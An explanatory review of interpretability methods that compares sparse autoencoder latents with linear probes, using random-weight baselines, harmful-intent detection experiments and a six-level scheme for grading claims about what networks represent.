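A latent may match a concept on fresh examples even if training contributed little to the match. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any chosen direction is usually about 0.02. The same formula, with dimensions in place of examples, gives about 0.10 for the best of 73,728 random directions. A latent pointing in that best direction would have a small but real correlation with a concept stored along the chosen direction. A researcher therefore needs to know how well an untrained version would do, as with linear probes on random vision networks.

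In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries while keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. In one version, the decoder's directions were fixed. In a "soft-frozen" version, they could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In a third, the encoder's weights stayed random, and only the thresholds and the decoder could change. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama 3 8B.

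The table shows how accurately the single best latent identified concepts such as a person's profession or the language of a text, averaged over several tasks. Guessing would score 50 per cent. BatchTopK and JumpReLU are kinds of sparse autoencoder. Where the researchers tried two ways of drawing the random values, the table gives the better result.

| Model and layer | Autoencoder | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
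|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | 72.1 | 69.2 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | 70.4 | 70.2 | 67.2 | 65.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | BatchTopK | 80.6 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 72.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | JumpReLU | 81.3 | 72.7 | 73.6 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | BatchTopK | 76.6 | 70.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | JumpReLU | 79.8 | 68.5 | 76.8 | 68.2 |

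Korznikov and colleagues conclude that frozen versions of the autoencoder match trained ones. This fits the results for layer 12 in Gemma, where the best frozen version is within three points of the trained one, better than those for layer 19, where the gap is five to eight points. With three training runs for each version, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons.

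The baselines also differ in how random they are. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6, so soft-frozen directions are far from arbitrary. When only the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when each latent should be active, and this test measures only activity. The frozen encoder is therefore the most relevant baseline for a search, since it comes closest to picking the best of many random directions. It did 5 to 12 points worse than the trained version but kept 60 to 80 per cent of the trained version's advantage over guessing. A single-latent accuracy of 70 per cent is thus weak evidence that training found a unit for the concept.

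In the same paper, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders recover known directions. They simulated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents. When some directions were active far more often than others, as seems likely in real networks, all four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the top-k kind recovered 43 per cent.

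Almost all the directions the autoencoders recovered were among the most common. In this simulation, the most common 9 per cent of directions account for roughly 59 per cent of all activity, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well and still have no latent for most of the directions in them. A quantity may therefore have no latent simply because it is rare. When all the directions were equally common, the top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them and the other three almost none, so the figures depend heavily on the autoencoder's design and the simulated data. In real activations, the top-k autoencoder had no such advantage over its frozen versions.

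### Untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random ones, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations as usual. For each of 100 latents per autoencoder, another language model wrote a description from example texts and used it to judge whether the latent was active on marked tokens.

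In the largest Pythia model, the descriptions worked about as well for the random versions as for the trained one. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower. As a check, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred, and scores fell to nearly chance.

Latents from random networks may be easy to describe because even a random network processes each word consistently, so later activations still carry information about which word it was. A latent that responds to one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, and found a difference between the networks. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, while latents from random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average description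 score is not evidence that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more.

Contrastive selection would probably return some "reasoning" latents even on an untrained transformer, such as one that activates on the word "Wait". Running the same selection on a copy of the model with randomised weights would show how many candidates to expect from wording alone. A latent that did better than those from the copy could still be tracking a longer phrase or a style of writing.

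## Harmful-intent detection and the 2025 comparisons of probes with sparse autoencoders

Ma and colleagues tested only latents. In a March 2025 blog post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both latents and whole activations for harmful intent, using the same data. A linear probe on the whole activation detected harmful requests almost perfectly, while probes on one or a few latents did worse. The team then cut back its research on sparse autoencoders.

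### Detecting harmful requests in Gemma 2

Smith and colleagues had no list of the model's real concepts to check a dictionary against, so they looked for a practical task that a good dictionary should make easier. They chose to train a probe that still works on data unlike its training data. A linear probe on the whole activation has thousands of weights and can pick up accidental differences between the two classes. If latents correspond to the model's own concepts, a top-k probe, which uses only a few latents, should have to rely on the important concepts. The team expected the ordinary probe to do better on familiar data and the top-k probe on unfamiliar data.

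The researchers labeled a request harmful if the user was asking for something harmful, whether or not the model refused. The harmful examples came from the benchmark HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make wording a less reliable sign of harmful intent, the researchers added jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's refusals) to some harmful requests. They also wrapped requests in instructions that made them harmless, such as asking how many words the text contains.

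| Set | Examples | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 4,046 | HarmBench and Alpaca, four jailbreaks, two innocuous wrappers |
| Validation | 1,014 | The same kinds of data |
| Shifted | 3,850 | Other sources, including harmless prompts that sound harmful, two new jailbreaks, two new wrappers |

The probes read layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the shifted set. No single latent could fit even the training set well. The team suspected that the sparse autoencoders, which came from Gemma Scope, lacked latents for conversation, so it trained them further on chats. This closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and on the shifted set the best single latent then came close to the linear probe in some cases.

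Smith and colleagues also tried top-k probes with between 2 and 50 latents. Five latents closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training set. Contrary to the team's prediction, these probes were nearly perfect on familiar data but distinctly worse on the shifted set, while the linear probe's performance barely dropped.

The limit on the number of latents was not the only problem. The researchers also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions, which combine all the active latents. These probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes on the real activations on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on the shifted set, or 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned dictionary. If these differences are in AUC, like the team's other scores, the original probe ranked a harmless request above a harmful one in at most about one in 1,000 pairs from the shifted set, compared with about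 one in 20 for the probe on reconstructions.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder discards relevant information, which tiling alone would not do. The reconstructions may instead keep the information but have different errors on unfamiliar prompts, causing a probe trained on familiar prompts to misclassify them. Training a new probe on reconstructions of half the shifted set and testing it on the other half would help distinguish these explanations.

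The team decided to prioritize fundamental research on sparse autoencoders less. It called its own result disheartening but said that result alone did not justify the change. Other groups had found that autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at steering models and removing knowledge from them. Dictionaries also had known faults, such as absorption, and the few clear successes tended to involve rather contrived tasks.

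### What the linear probe detected

At first, the two classes differed in ways unrelated to harmful intent, which would have made an AUC of 0.999 less impressive. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating the classes seemed to respond to question marks. Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. The classes also differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The team removed these cues before the final comparison.

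This clean-up probably helped the linear probe, which would presumably have learned the same cues otherwise. The latents were useful for finding faults in the data, but the comparison of AUCs doesn't measure that. The researchers thought they could have found the faults by other means, given more time.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested how much probes for harmful requests depend on wording. The probes clearly beat classifiers that used only the words on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset also did not work on another. AUC can hide this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in a new dataset is higher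 by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but a fixed threshold can flag far more prompts.

Probes in other experiments still decode harmful intent well above chance. The probes in *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) had AUCs above 0.9 on held-out data, and probes on single early or late layers reached about 0.9. Smith and colleagues' probe may therefore owe part of its near-perfect score to its particular datasets, but these results are strong evidence that language models encode at least some information about harmful intent.

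### 113 datasets and four difficult conditions

A comparison on one task could easily be unrepresentative. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline appeared on the front page and whether one sentence follows logically from another. They again used mainly Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

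For each task, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The five baseline methods all used the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

They asked whether someone who already had the baselines would gain anything from adding SAE probes, rather than which probe was best on average. They called this the "quiver of arrows" approach. For each task, they picked the baseline with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. Then they added the SAE probes to the set of methods and repeated the procedure. The change in test AUC measures the benefit of having SAE probes.

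Choosing on validation data avoids the same bias that arises in a search for the best latent. Suppose that two methods both have a true AUC of 0.80, and that their test scores vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 0.02. The higher of the two test scores is then, on average,

0.80 + 0.02/√π ≈ 0.811

A researcher who picked the best method by test score would report a false gain of 0.011. If the choice depends only on separate validation data, the expected test score remains 0.80. Kantamneni and Engels write in a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that they nearly made this mistake. SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets until the researchers stopped picking the best method by test score.

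With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. This was unsurprising, since a linear probe needs little help with that much data. The researchers therefore tried four conditions in which they thought a small set of meaningful latents might help.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes |
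| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | Test inputs altered in 8 datasets, for example by translation | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resembled the test data. SAE probes did not improve average test performance in any of the four conditions, even though the selection procedure chose them for as many as 40 datasets in some settings. Under covariate shift, they often generalised worse than logistic regression.

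Kantamneni and colleagues also examined an earlier report from Anthropic that SAE probes had a slight advantage. That study took each latent's highest value across all the tokens in a prompt. On 60 of the 113 datasets, doing the same raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes won from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent, but the baselines still read only the last token. When the researchers added a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7 per cent. They also compared eight sparse autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, and found no significant improvement in probing over that time.

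### Usefulness and existence

People have taken these results to show that latents are less useful than ordinary probes, that no latent tracks the quantity, or that the network lacks the quantity altogether. Let D be the score of the best probe on whole activations, K the score of the best top-k probe and S the score of the best single latent. The three conclusions are then different inequalities:

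- latents are less useful for the task if K < D
- no latent in the dictionary tracks the quantity if S < τ, the standard for a feature-level claim
- the quantity is not decodable if D is no better than the baseline

Both studies tested how useful latents are, and both support the conclusion that latents are less useful for detecting a quantity that the researcher can already label. The evidence is stronger because it covers 113 tasks and several difficult conditions. One weakness is that every task used the same layer, which Kantamneni and colleagues chose because the baselines did best there. A commenter on the follow-up post objected that a quantity might have a few clear latents at another layer, and that a poor choice of layer would hurt top-k probes more than baselines. The person who replied agreed that the choice somewhat favoured the baselines but doubted that it made much difference.

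Harmful intent was almost perfectly decodable in Smith and colleagues' data (D = 0.999), which contradicts the claim that the network lacks this quantity. They mention the possibility that harmful intent is not a fundamental concept for the model and that the linear probe combines many other concepts. This is a hypothesis about how Gemma encodes harmful intent, which would be decodable either way.

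Whether any latent tracks harmful intent depends on τ and on the dictionary. No latent matched the linear probe, so setting τ at 0.999 would exclude them all. At a lower τ, the best latent from a fine-tuned dictionary might pass. Fine-tuning the dictionaries raised the single-latent scores without changing Gemma, so the original dictionaries' low scores were partly due to the text they were trained on. The negative feature-level result therefore applies only to the chosen τ and the tested dictionaries, which don't include any for other layers or models.

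The 113-dataset study gives even less reason to conclude that latents don't track quantities. A latent with an AUC of 0.97 scores lower than a probe with an AUC of 0.98, but it may still track the quantity very well. Some single latents in the study were excellent detectors. One identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

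Another latent identified whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They then gave the model the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent was most active in English and did not activate on the French phrase. It tracks the English phrase well but the idea of a living room poorly, which explains its failure on the French sentences.

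A single latent's score can also be misleadingly high or low. A latent for strings of numbers identified headlines from the Obama years with an AUC of 0.78, presumably because of an accidental difference between the headlines. A latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text scored only 0.76 on CoLA, a standard set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but some of the set's labels were doubtful. When three language models labelled 1,000 of the sentences, their majority label differed from the official one for 25 per cent. On those sentences, the latent agreed with the majority label more often than logistic regression did. Language models make mistakes about grammar too, but the latent was probably a better detector than its score suggested.

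### Would the right latents have helped?

Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why top-k probes did poorly on the shifted set. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. The dictionary may lack some relevant directions or have learned them badly. It may also contain latents for misleading cues that are just as clean as those for the real signal, in which case nothing would lead a top-k probe to select the real signal over the cues. They guess that a mixture of these is responsible. Better autoencoders would probably fix only the missing or badly learned directions.

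In the discussion of the post, the researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment tested sparse autoencoders less than it tested the theory that classifiers generalise better if they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. He argued that even if a dictionary decomposed activations perfectly, top-k probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede of their own study that a basis of "true" representations might give only a mild advantage.

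A top-k probe can fail even when the dictionary is perfect. Suppose a quantity is the sum of 100 independent concepts of equal variance, and the dictionary has one latent for each. A top-20 probe explains only 20 per cent of the variance, while a linear probe on the whole activation can explain all of it. This can't fully explain the harmful-intent results, because about 20 latents separated the familiar examples almost perfectly. If many concepts are involved, the remaining ones must matter mainly on the shifted set.

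Marks suggested that a fairer test would have people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe may rely on. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to this, with a language model in place of people. For three tasks, the model ranked the eight most informative latents by how relevant their descriptions were. In two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, which was small compared with the drop caused by the shift. In the third task, recognising politicians, the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight latents. Results from only three tasks are weak evidence about what careful human selection could achieve.

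Nanda, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so it counts against autoencoders if linear probes can do it and latents can't. He would have accepted a slightly worse score from the latents, but thought a large gap meant the dictionary had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a true concept or because the autoencoders are poor. His point about practical value still holds despite the objection. But a large gap doesn't show that a dictionary is bad, since Marks's perfect dictionary could have one too.

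### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) accept in *Position* that sparse autoencoders have often done worse than simple baselines at detecting a known concept, such as harmful intent, or steering with it. They argue that autoencoders are much better suited to discovering concepts that the researcher could not have named in advance. A probe can't easily do this, because someone has to decide what to label before training it.

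One of their examples is a study of news headlines and the engagement each received. The researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selected latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. The descriptions served as hypotheses about what attracts readers. The method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than the alternative methods did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

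In another example, a language model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Just after that line, units for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active. This suggested that the model was planning the end of the second line, and interventions supported that interpretation. A researcher would have had little reason to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point in the text.

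An unreliable latent does less damage when researchers use it only to find hypotheses. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests attract readers, the researcher can label which headlines are about protests and test the idea without using the latent again. But a detector for harmful requests makes a mistake every time its latents fail to respond to one.

Peng and colleagues attribute the poor results for known concepts partly to the information that an autoencoder loses when it reconstructs activations. That loss can't explain why the single latents did badly on familiar requests in Smith and colleagues' experiment, where reconstruction lowered a linear probe's score by only about 0.002. Using only one latent must have mattered more there.

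The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits the results better, though probes can also help discover unknown concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues first noticed through an autoencoder latent that, in a dataset of human and AI text, the AI text ended with a full stop more often. They later found that their logistic regression probe would have revealed this too, since it was most active on punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text. They still thought latents were more convenient and more likely to reveal a cue that was only the second or third most important.

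Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are useful, without claiming that an autoencoder's dictionary is complete. A dictionary can yield many interesting discoveries and still have no latent for the quantity a particular researcher is looking for.

### Changes since March 2025

By December 2025, the Google DeepMind team had reached much the same view. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says its prediction that sparse probes would generalise better had mostly proved false. It calls autoencoders a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but recommends building a labelled dataset when it is clear what to study. It acknowledges one counterexample, a study in which autoencoders seemed better at detecting personal information, although they lost the comparison when the data were only in English. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the same month,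 Nanda (2025) called autoencoders "pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but said they had performed worse than linear probes and steering vectors on known concepts.

The team kept using autoencoders and making them for others. Later that month it released a new collection covering every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, with versions fine-tuned for the chat models. The autoencoders were trained with a matryoshka loss to reduce absorption. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that fundamental research on such tools was still a low priority. Smith and Nanda also supervised a project that used autoencoders to analyse data. Meanwhile, Google was adding probes to deployed versions of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

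Other groups have continued to work on autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes a new variety that averages over whole turns of a conversation. Researchers are also challenging the negative results on known concepts. Peng and colleagues cite increasingly positive findings, especially when cost matters. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) describes a reply to AxBench, the benchmark on which prompting and other simple methods had beaten autoencoders at steering. According to the reply, autoencoders can outperform those methods.

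## Choosing the level of a claim and justifying it

People drew three different conclusions from the harmful-intent results because they didn't separate the claims those results could support. People could make the same mistake with the other six experiments. For each quantity, the table lists the claim researchers made or tested and the strongest claim the evidence supports.

| Quantity | Claim made or tested | Evidence | Strongest claim supported |
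|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | One neuron holds almost all the sentiment information | On IMDB, the neuron alone is right 92.3 per cent of the time, and a probe on all the other neurons 91.8 per cent | Feature-level: the neuron tracks sentiment, but not exclusively |
| Positions in an image | A successful linear probe shows that positions dominate the representation | The probe's R² is 0.86 to 0.91 in six pretrained networks, but positions explain at most 26 per cent of the activations' variance | Representation-level: pretrained networks beat random ones, though not raw pixels |
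| Truth of a statement | The latents most aligned with a truth probe are mostly not the ones the model uses | On held-out statements, ablating shared latents flips 12.2 per cent of answers, and ablating probe-only latents 8.5 per cent | Representation-level for truth, plus use of the shared latents as a group |
| First letter of a word | One latent tracks each letter | The S latent has an F1 score of 0.81 but misses "short", which a linear probe gets right | Feature-level at a moderate standard, with known exceptions |
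| Day of the week | Models place the days on a circle and compute with it | Moving an activation around the circle moves the answer in two models | Representation-level, plus use of two coordinates together |
| Reasoning | Some latents track reasoning | None of 248 latents passed a test with counterexamples | Neither: the latents failed, and nobody probed whole activations |
| Harmful intent | Probes on a few latents generalise better than a linear probe | The linear probe's AUC on unfamiliar prompts is 0.999, and probes on latents do distinctly worse | Representation-level |

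Only the sentiment neuron and the first-letter latents support a claim about a single unit. The results for truth and weekdays include evidence that the model uses what the probe reads, which neither representation-level nor feature-level claims cover. Sorting this evidence requires more than two levels.

### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels:

- **L1, representation.** Some decoder predicts the quantity from the activation better than a named predictor that doesn't use the activation.
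- **L2, accessibility.** A decoder from a stated class reaches an R² of at least 1 − ε, for a chosen tolerance ε.
- **L3, identification.** A method recovers the directions themselves from a sample of activations, apart from their order, sign and length.
- **L4, functional substitution.** The network behaves as before when a reconstruction replaces the activation.
- **L5, causal deployment.** Intervening on the quantity's representation changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
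- **L6, mechanistic faithfulness.** The account predicts the results of interventions that played no part in building it.

A representation-level claim belongs at L1 or L2. A feature-level claim is a special case of L2 in which the decoder may read only one unit from a fixed set. A latent can track a quantity without pointing along the direction in which the network stores it. Hedging in a narrow dictionary produces such latents. A feature-level claim is therefore not an L3 claim, though the two are easily confused.

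The levels run roughly from weaker to stronger, but Shi and colleagues warn against assuming that each level implies the ones below it. L2 implies L1 if its tolerance is strict enough to beat the baseline, but it doesn't imply L3. For example, if the sixty-four mixed variables are normally distributed, a linear probe recovers each one perfectly, yet no method can find their directions without labels.

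L4 doesn't imply L3 either. In the example of the word "short", the dictionary with the absorbing latent rebuilds the activation exactly, so the network's behaviour can't change, but one of the two original directions is missing from the dictionary. L4 also doesn't imply L6, because a substitute can give the right output on ordinary inputs but respond differently from the original when someone intervenes on its parts.

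The words "through the claimed pathway" in L5 exclude a particular kind of false success. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe a known counterexample in which patching changes a model's answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. A layer of two neurons is enough to show it. Suppose that

h = (q, 0)

where q is +1 or −1, and that later layers ignore the first neuron but respond to the second. Now patch along the direction (1, 1)/√2, from an input with q = 1 to an input with q = −1. The component along that direction rises from −1/√2 to 1/√2, so patching adds (1, 1) to the activation and turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The output changes because the second neuron has moved from 0 to 1. A researcher might conclude that the network was using q, when it had been ignoring q all along.

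### Starting from the use

The choice of level should start with what the result is for. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests needs a probe that works on requests unlike its training data, whether it reads one latent or thousands of neurons. Someone auditing a model for sensitive information, such as an applicant's ethnicity, may need only an L1 claim, because it is a problem if any decoder can recover the information.

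Barez and colleagues list this kind of audit among the proper uses of probes, along with comparing layers, sorting cases for closer study and suggesting hypotheses for causal tests. They advise against using a probe's accuracy to claim that a model uses a property or to judge whether the model is safe. They also advise against concluding from low accuracy that the property is absent.

Some uses need a feature-level claim. An engineer who wants to edit one latent without affecting anything else has to know what that latent tracks and where it fails. Switching off latent 6510 would not affect the S in "short", and editing a latent with low precision would cause unintended changes. Placing a unit in a circuit (a set of components that together carry out a computation) also requires knowing what that unit contributes.

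The edit itself needs care because a dictionary never rebuilds an activation perfectly. Replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference,

h′ = h + D(f′ − f)

where f holds the latents' original values and f′ their edited ones. This keeps the part of the activation that the dictionary misses, as Tiwari and colleagues' ablation of truth latents also did.

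Changing a model's behaviour doesn't always require a unit. In a benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. A direction computed from the difference between average activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same approach applied to an autoencoder's latents scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the gap can't be attributed to the latents alone. Still, someone who only wanted the model to answer in the right language would have had no reason to use a latent.

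### Decoder, baseline and refutation

The next choice is the class of decoders. Davies and Khakzar (2024) give arguments for both linear and nonlinear probes in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. A linear probe is less able to learn the task by itself, and a classifier's last layer has to make its classes linearly separable anyway. Earlier layers don't have to, so they may encode a quantity in a form that only a nonlinear probe can decode.

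As an extreme case, Barez and colleagues consider a system that captions images by feeding a fixed image encoder's output to a language model. One could call the language model a probe, but its fluent captions depend on much that it learned for itself. They prefer simple probes where possible and urge caution when only a nonlinear one succeeds. The intended use of a claim can often settle which probes to allow. A monitor that has to run on every request with little compute will probably be linear, so the claim should be about linear probes. An audit for private information should allow any decoder that an attacker might train.

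For a feature-level claim, the researcher specifies the dictionary instead, including its layer, size, sparsity, training text and seed. Each of these matters. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a simulation with 128 known directions in which a top-k autoencoder recovered 98.4 per cent of the directions with 20 active latents, but only 23.4 per cent with 50.

The baseline should test the rival explanation that the researcher most needs to rule out. It could be a network with random weights if the claim is about what training added, or a classifier that sees only the text if the wording might give the answer away.

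Finally, the researcher states what result would refute the claim. This is harder for representation-level claims, which say that some decoder in a class succeeds, because a failed attempt might mean only that training didn't find that decoder or had too little data. A feature-level claim covers a finite set of units, so a researcher can test all of them. To make a representation-level claim equally testable, the researcher has to specify the training procedure and the amount of data as well as the decoder class.

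Before seeing any results, a researcher might write: "A linear probe on layer 20, trained by this procedure on 4,000 labelled prompts, will have an AUC of at least 0.95 on prompts from new sources, and will beat a classifier given only the words." The claim is false if either prediction fails. The test set must also be large enough to show whether the claim holds. With an accuracy near 90 per cent, 400 test examples give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 90 per cent from 91.

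The feature-level version would be that one latent in a named dictionary will meet a set F1 score on fresh examples, including difficult ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a few selected texts that activate a latent as weak evidence for its description, correct predictions on unseen texts with and without the property as moderate evidence, and tests with near misses and counterexamples as stronger evidence. Such tests can matter a lot, because the problem with the reasoning latents appeared only when Ma and colleagues changed the wording.

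### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A claim that the model uses a set of units needs interventions, and Barez and colleagues propose three scores for judging them. Let M be the average of some measure of a behaviour, such as accuracy. For a set of units S,

necessity = 1 − M(S replaced) / M(original)

sufficiency = M(everything except S replaced) / M(original)

specificity = |effect of S on the target behaviour| / Σ |effect of S on each behaviour|

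"Replaced" means that the units' real values are swapped for reference values, such as averages. The effect of S on a behaviour is the drop in the behaviour's measure when S is replaced. The sum covers the target behaviour and a list of control behaviours. Barez and colleagues compare the necessity and sufficiency scores with those of random sets of the same size.

The scores depend heavily on the choice of M. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 90 per cent accuracy, and replacing S reduces it to guessing, at 50 per cent. The model has lost the ability entirely, but if M is raw accuracy, the necessity of S is only 1 − 50/90, or 0.44. A useless set of units would have a sufficiency of 50/90, or 0.56, because guessing alone gives 50 per cent accuracy. If M is instead accuracy minus the 50 points expected from guessing, the two scores are 1 and 0, as they should be.

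Specificity depends on the list of controls. If S changes the target by 0.4 and each of four controls by 0.1, its specificity is 0.5. With nine such controls, its specificity falls to 0.31, even though its effect on the target and on each control is the same. The researcher should therefore choose the controls in advance and report each effect as well as the ratio.

Tests of necessity and sufficiency can give opposite results for a single unit. Suppose a network gives an answer when either of two neurons is active, and both normally are. Setting one to zero doesn't change the answer, and either one alone can produce it, so each has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. If the answer requires both neurons, each has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. In either network, the pair scores 1 on both measures. This is one reason to test groups of units, as Arora and colleagues did for subject-verb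 agreement, as well as single units.

Few findings meet all the criteria. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour. They also admit that the thresholds for success are partly arbitrary.

An intervention can also have an effect just because it is large. Tiwari and colleagues checked this for their truth latents. Removing the 16 latents most aligned with the probe took away 13.9 per cent of the activation's length, compared with 5.7 per cent for the 16 shared latents, yet it flipped about half as many answers. The size of the change therefore doesn't explain why the shared latents mattered more. But the experiment covered only true-or-false questions, so the latents might affect many other tasks just as much.

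### The dispute over the basic unit

Researchers must decide what kind of unit to name. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* treats the many meanings of "feature" as a sign of disagreement about the right level of analysis, not just of careless language.

According to the strong feature hypothesis, every quantity in a network's computation has its own direction, and each direction has one meaning that a person could understand. A large enough dictionary would then describe the whole computation. The best argument for the hypothesis is that researchers have found directions for a great many quantities, larger dictionaries keep adding more, and superposition explains how so many could fit. It would also be very useful if true, because people could check a model for dangerous content by going through its dictionary.

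Lewis Smith, who worked on the harmful-intent comparison, accepts that many quantities have directions but doubts that all of them do. He also doubts that "one meaning" is a clear idea. "Dog" might be a simple concept or a combination of breeds, and a larger dictionary could always divide it further. At the extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every training example, which would reconstruct the activations well but explain nothing.

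Other units might have a clear job but no meaning in terms of the text. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a variable to count the repetitions, and someone who looked only at the program's inputs would struggle to say what that variable stands for. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that such a counter could still have its own direction, but this supports only the claim that units have directions, not the claim that their meanings are understandable.

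Smith's most far-reaching objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can act on knowledge it doesn't explicitly store. A chess program may prefer one move because it has searched 200 moves ahead, without storing any value that records why. A transformer's fixed number of layers leaves little room for such a search before each token, and Smith would be surprised to find one there. He uses the example mainly to show that explicit storage isn't the only possibility. If he is right, the objection also limits probes, because a probe on one layer can't read a quantity that the layer's activations don't contain.

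Much research on dictionaries doesn't depend on the strong hypothesis. Researchers can find examples of worrying content as long as some of it is represented by directions. They would need a complete dictionary to guarantee that a model has no such content, and the absorption and seed experiments give little reason to expect one.

A different view takes populations of units, or the curved surfaces that their activity traces, as basic. Bhalla and colleagues appeal to neuroscience, where continuous quantities typically belong to populations of cells, each responding to part of the range and overlapping with its neighbours. Simple arithmetic shows how a population can be precise when its members are not. Suppose that n units, at least three, have preferred angles θᵢ spaced evenly around a circle, and that each responds to an angle θ with strength cos(θ − θᵢ). Each unit alone gives the same response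 to two different angles, except at its highest and lowest points. But adding up the preferred directions, each weighted by its unit's response, gives

Σ cos(θ − θᵢ)(cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ) = (n/2)(cos θ, sin θ)

which determines the angle exactly. Describing the units one by one would miss this. The weekday experiments add causal evidence.

The objection to population-level claims is that they are too easy to support. A decoder that reads the whole layer can do anything a decoder that reads one unit can, so a claim about a population has fewer ways to fail, and we learn less when it succeeds. Such a claim becomes informative when it specifies a small group of units or a particular shape, as the claim that weekdays are represented on a circle did.

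*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) proposes another unit, the product of a vector for a filler and a vector for its role. In "the dog chased the cat", "dog" fills the role of chaser and "cat" the role of chased. Multiplying each word's vector by its role's vector gives "the cat chased the dog" a different representation, although the words are the same. An analysis could find a "dog" unit and a "cat" unit and still miss who chased whom. The paper argues that analysis will fail if it starts from the wrong units, but it claims only that some causally important units have this form in many cases, which does not rule out other kinds.

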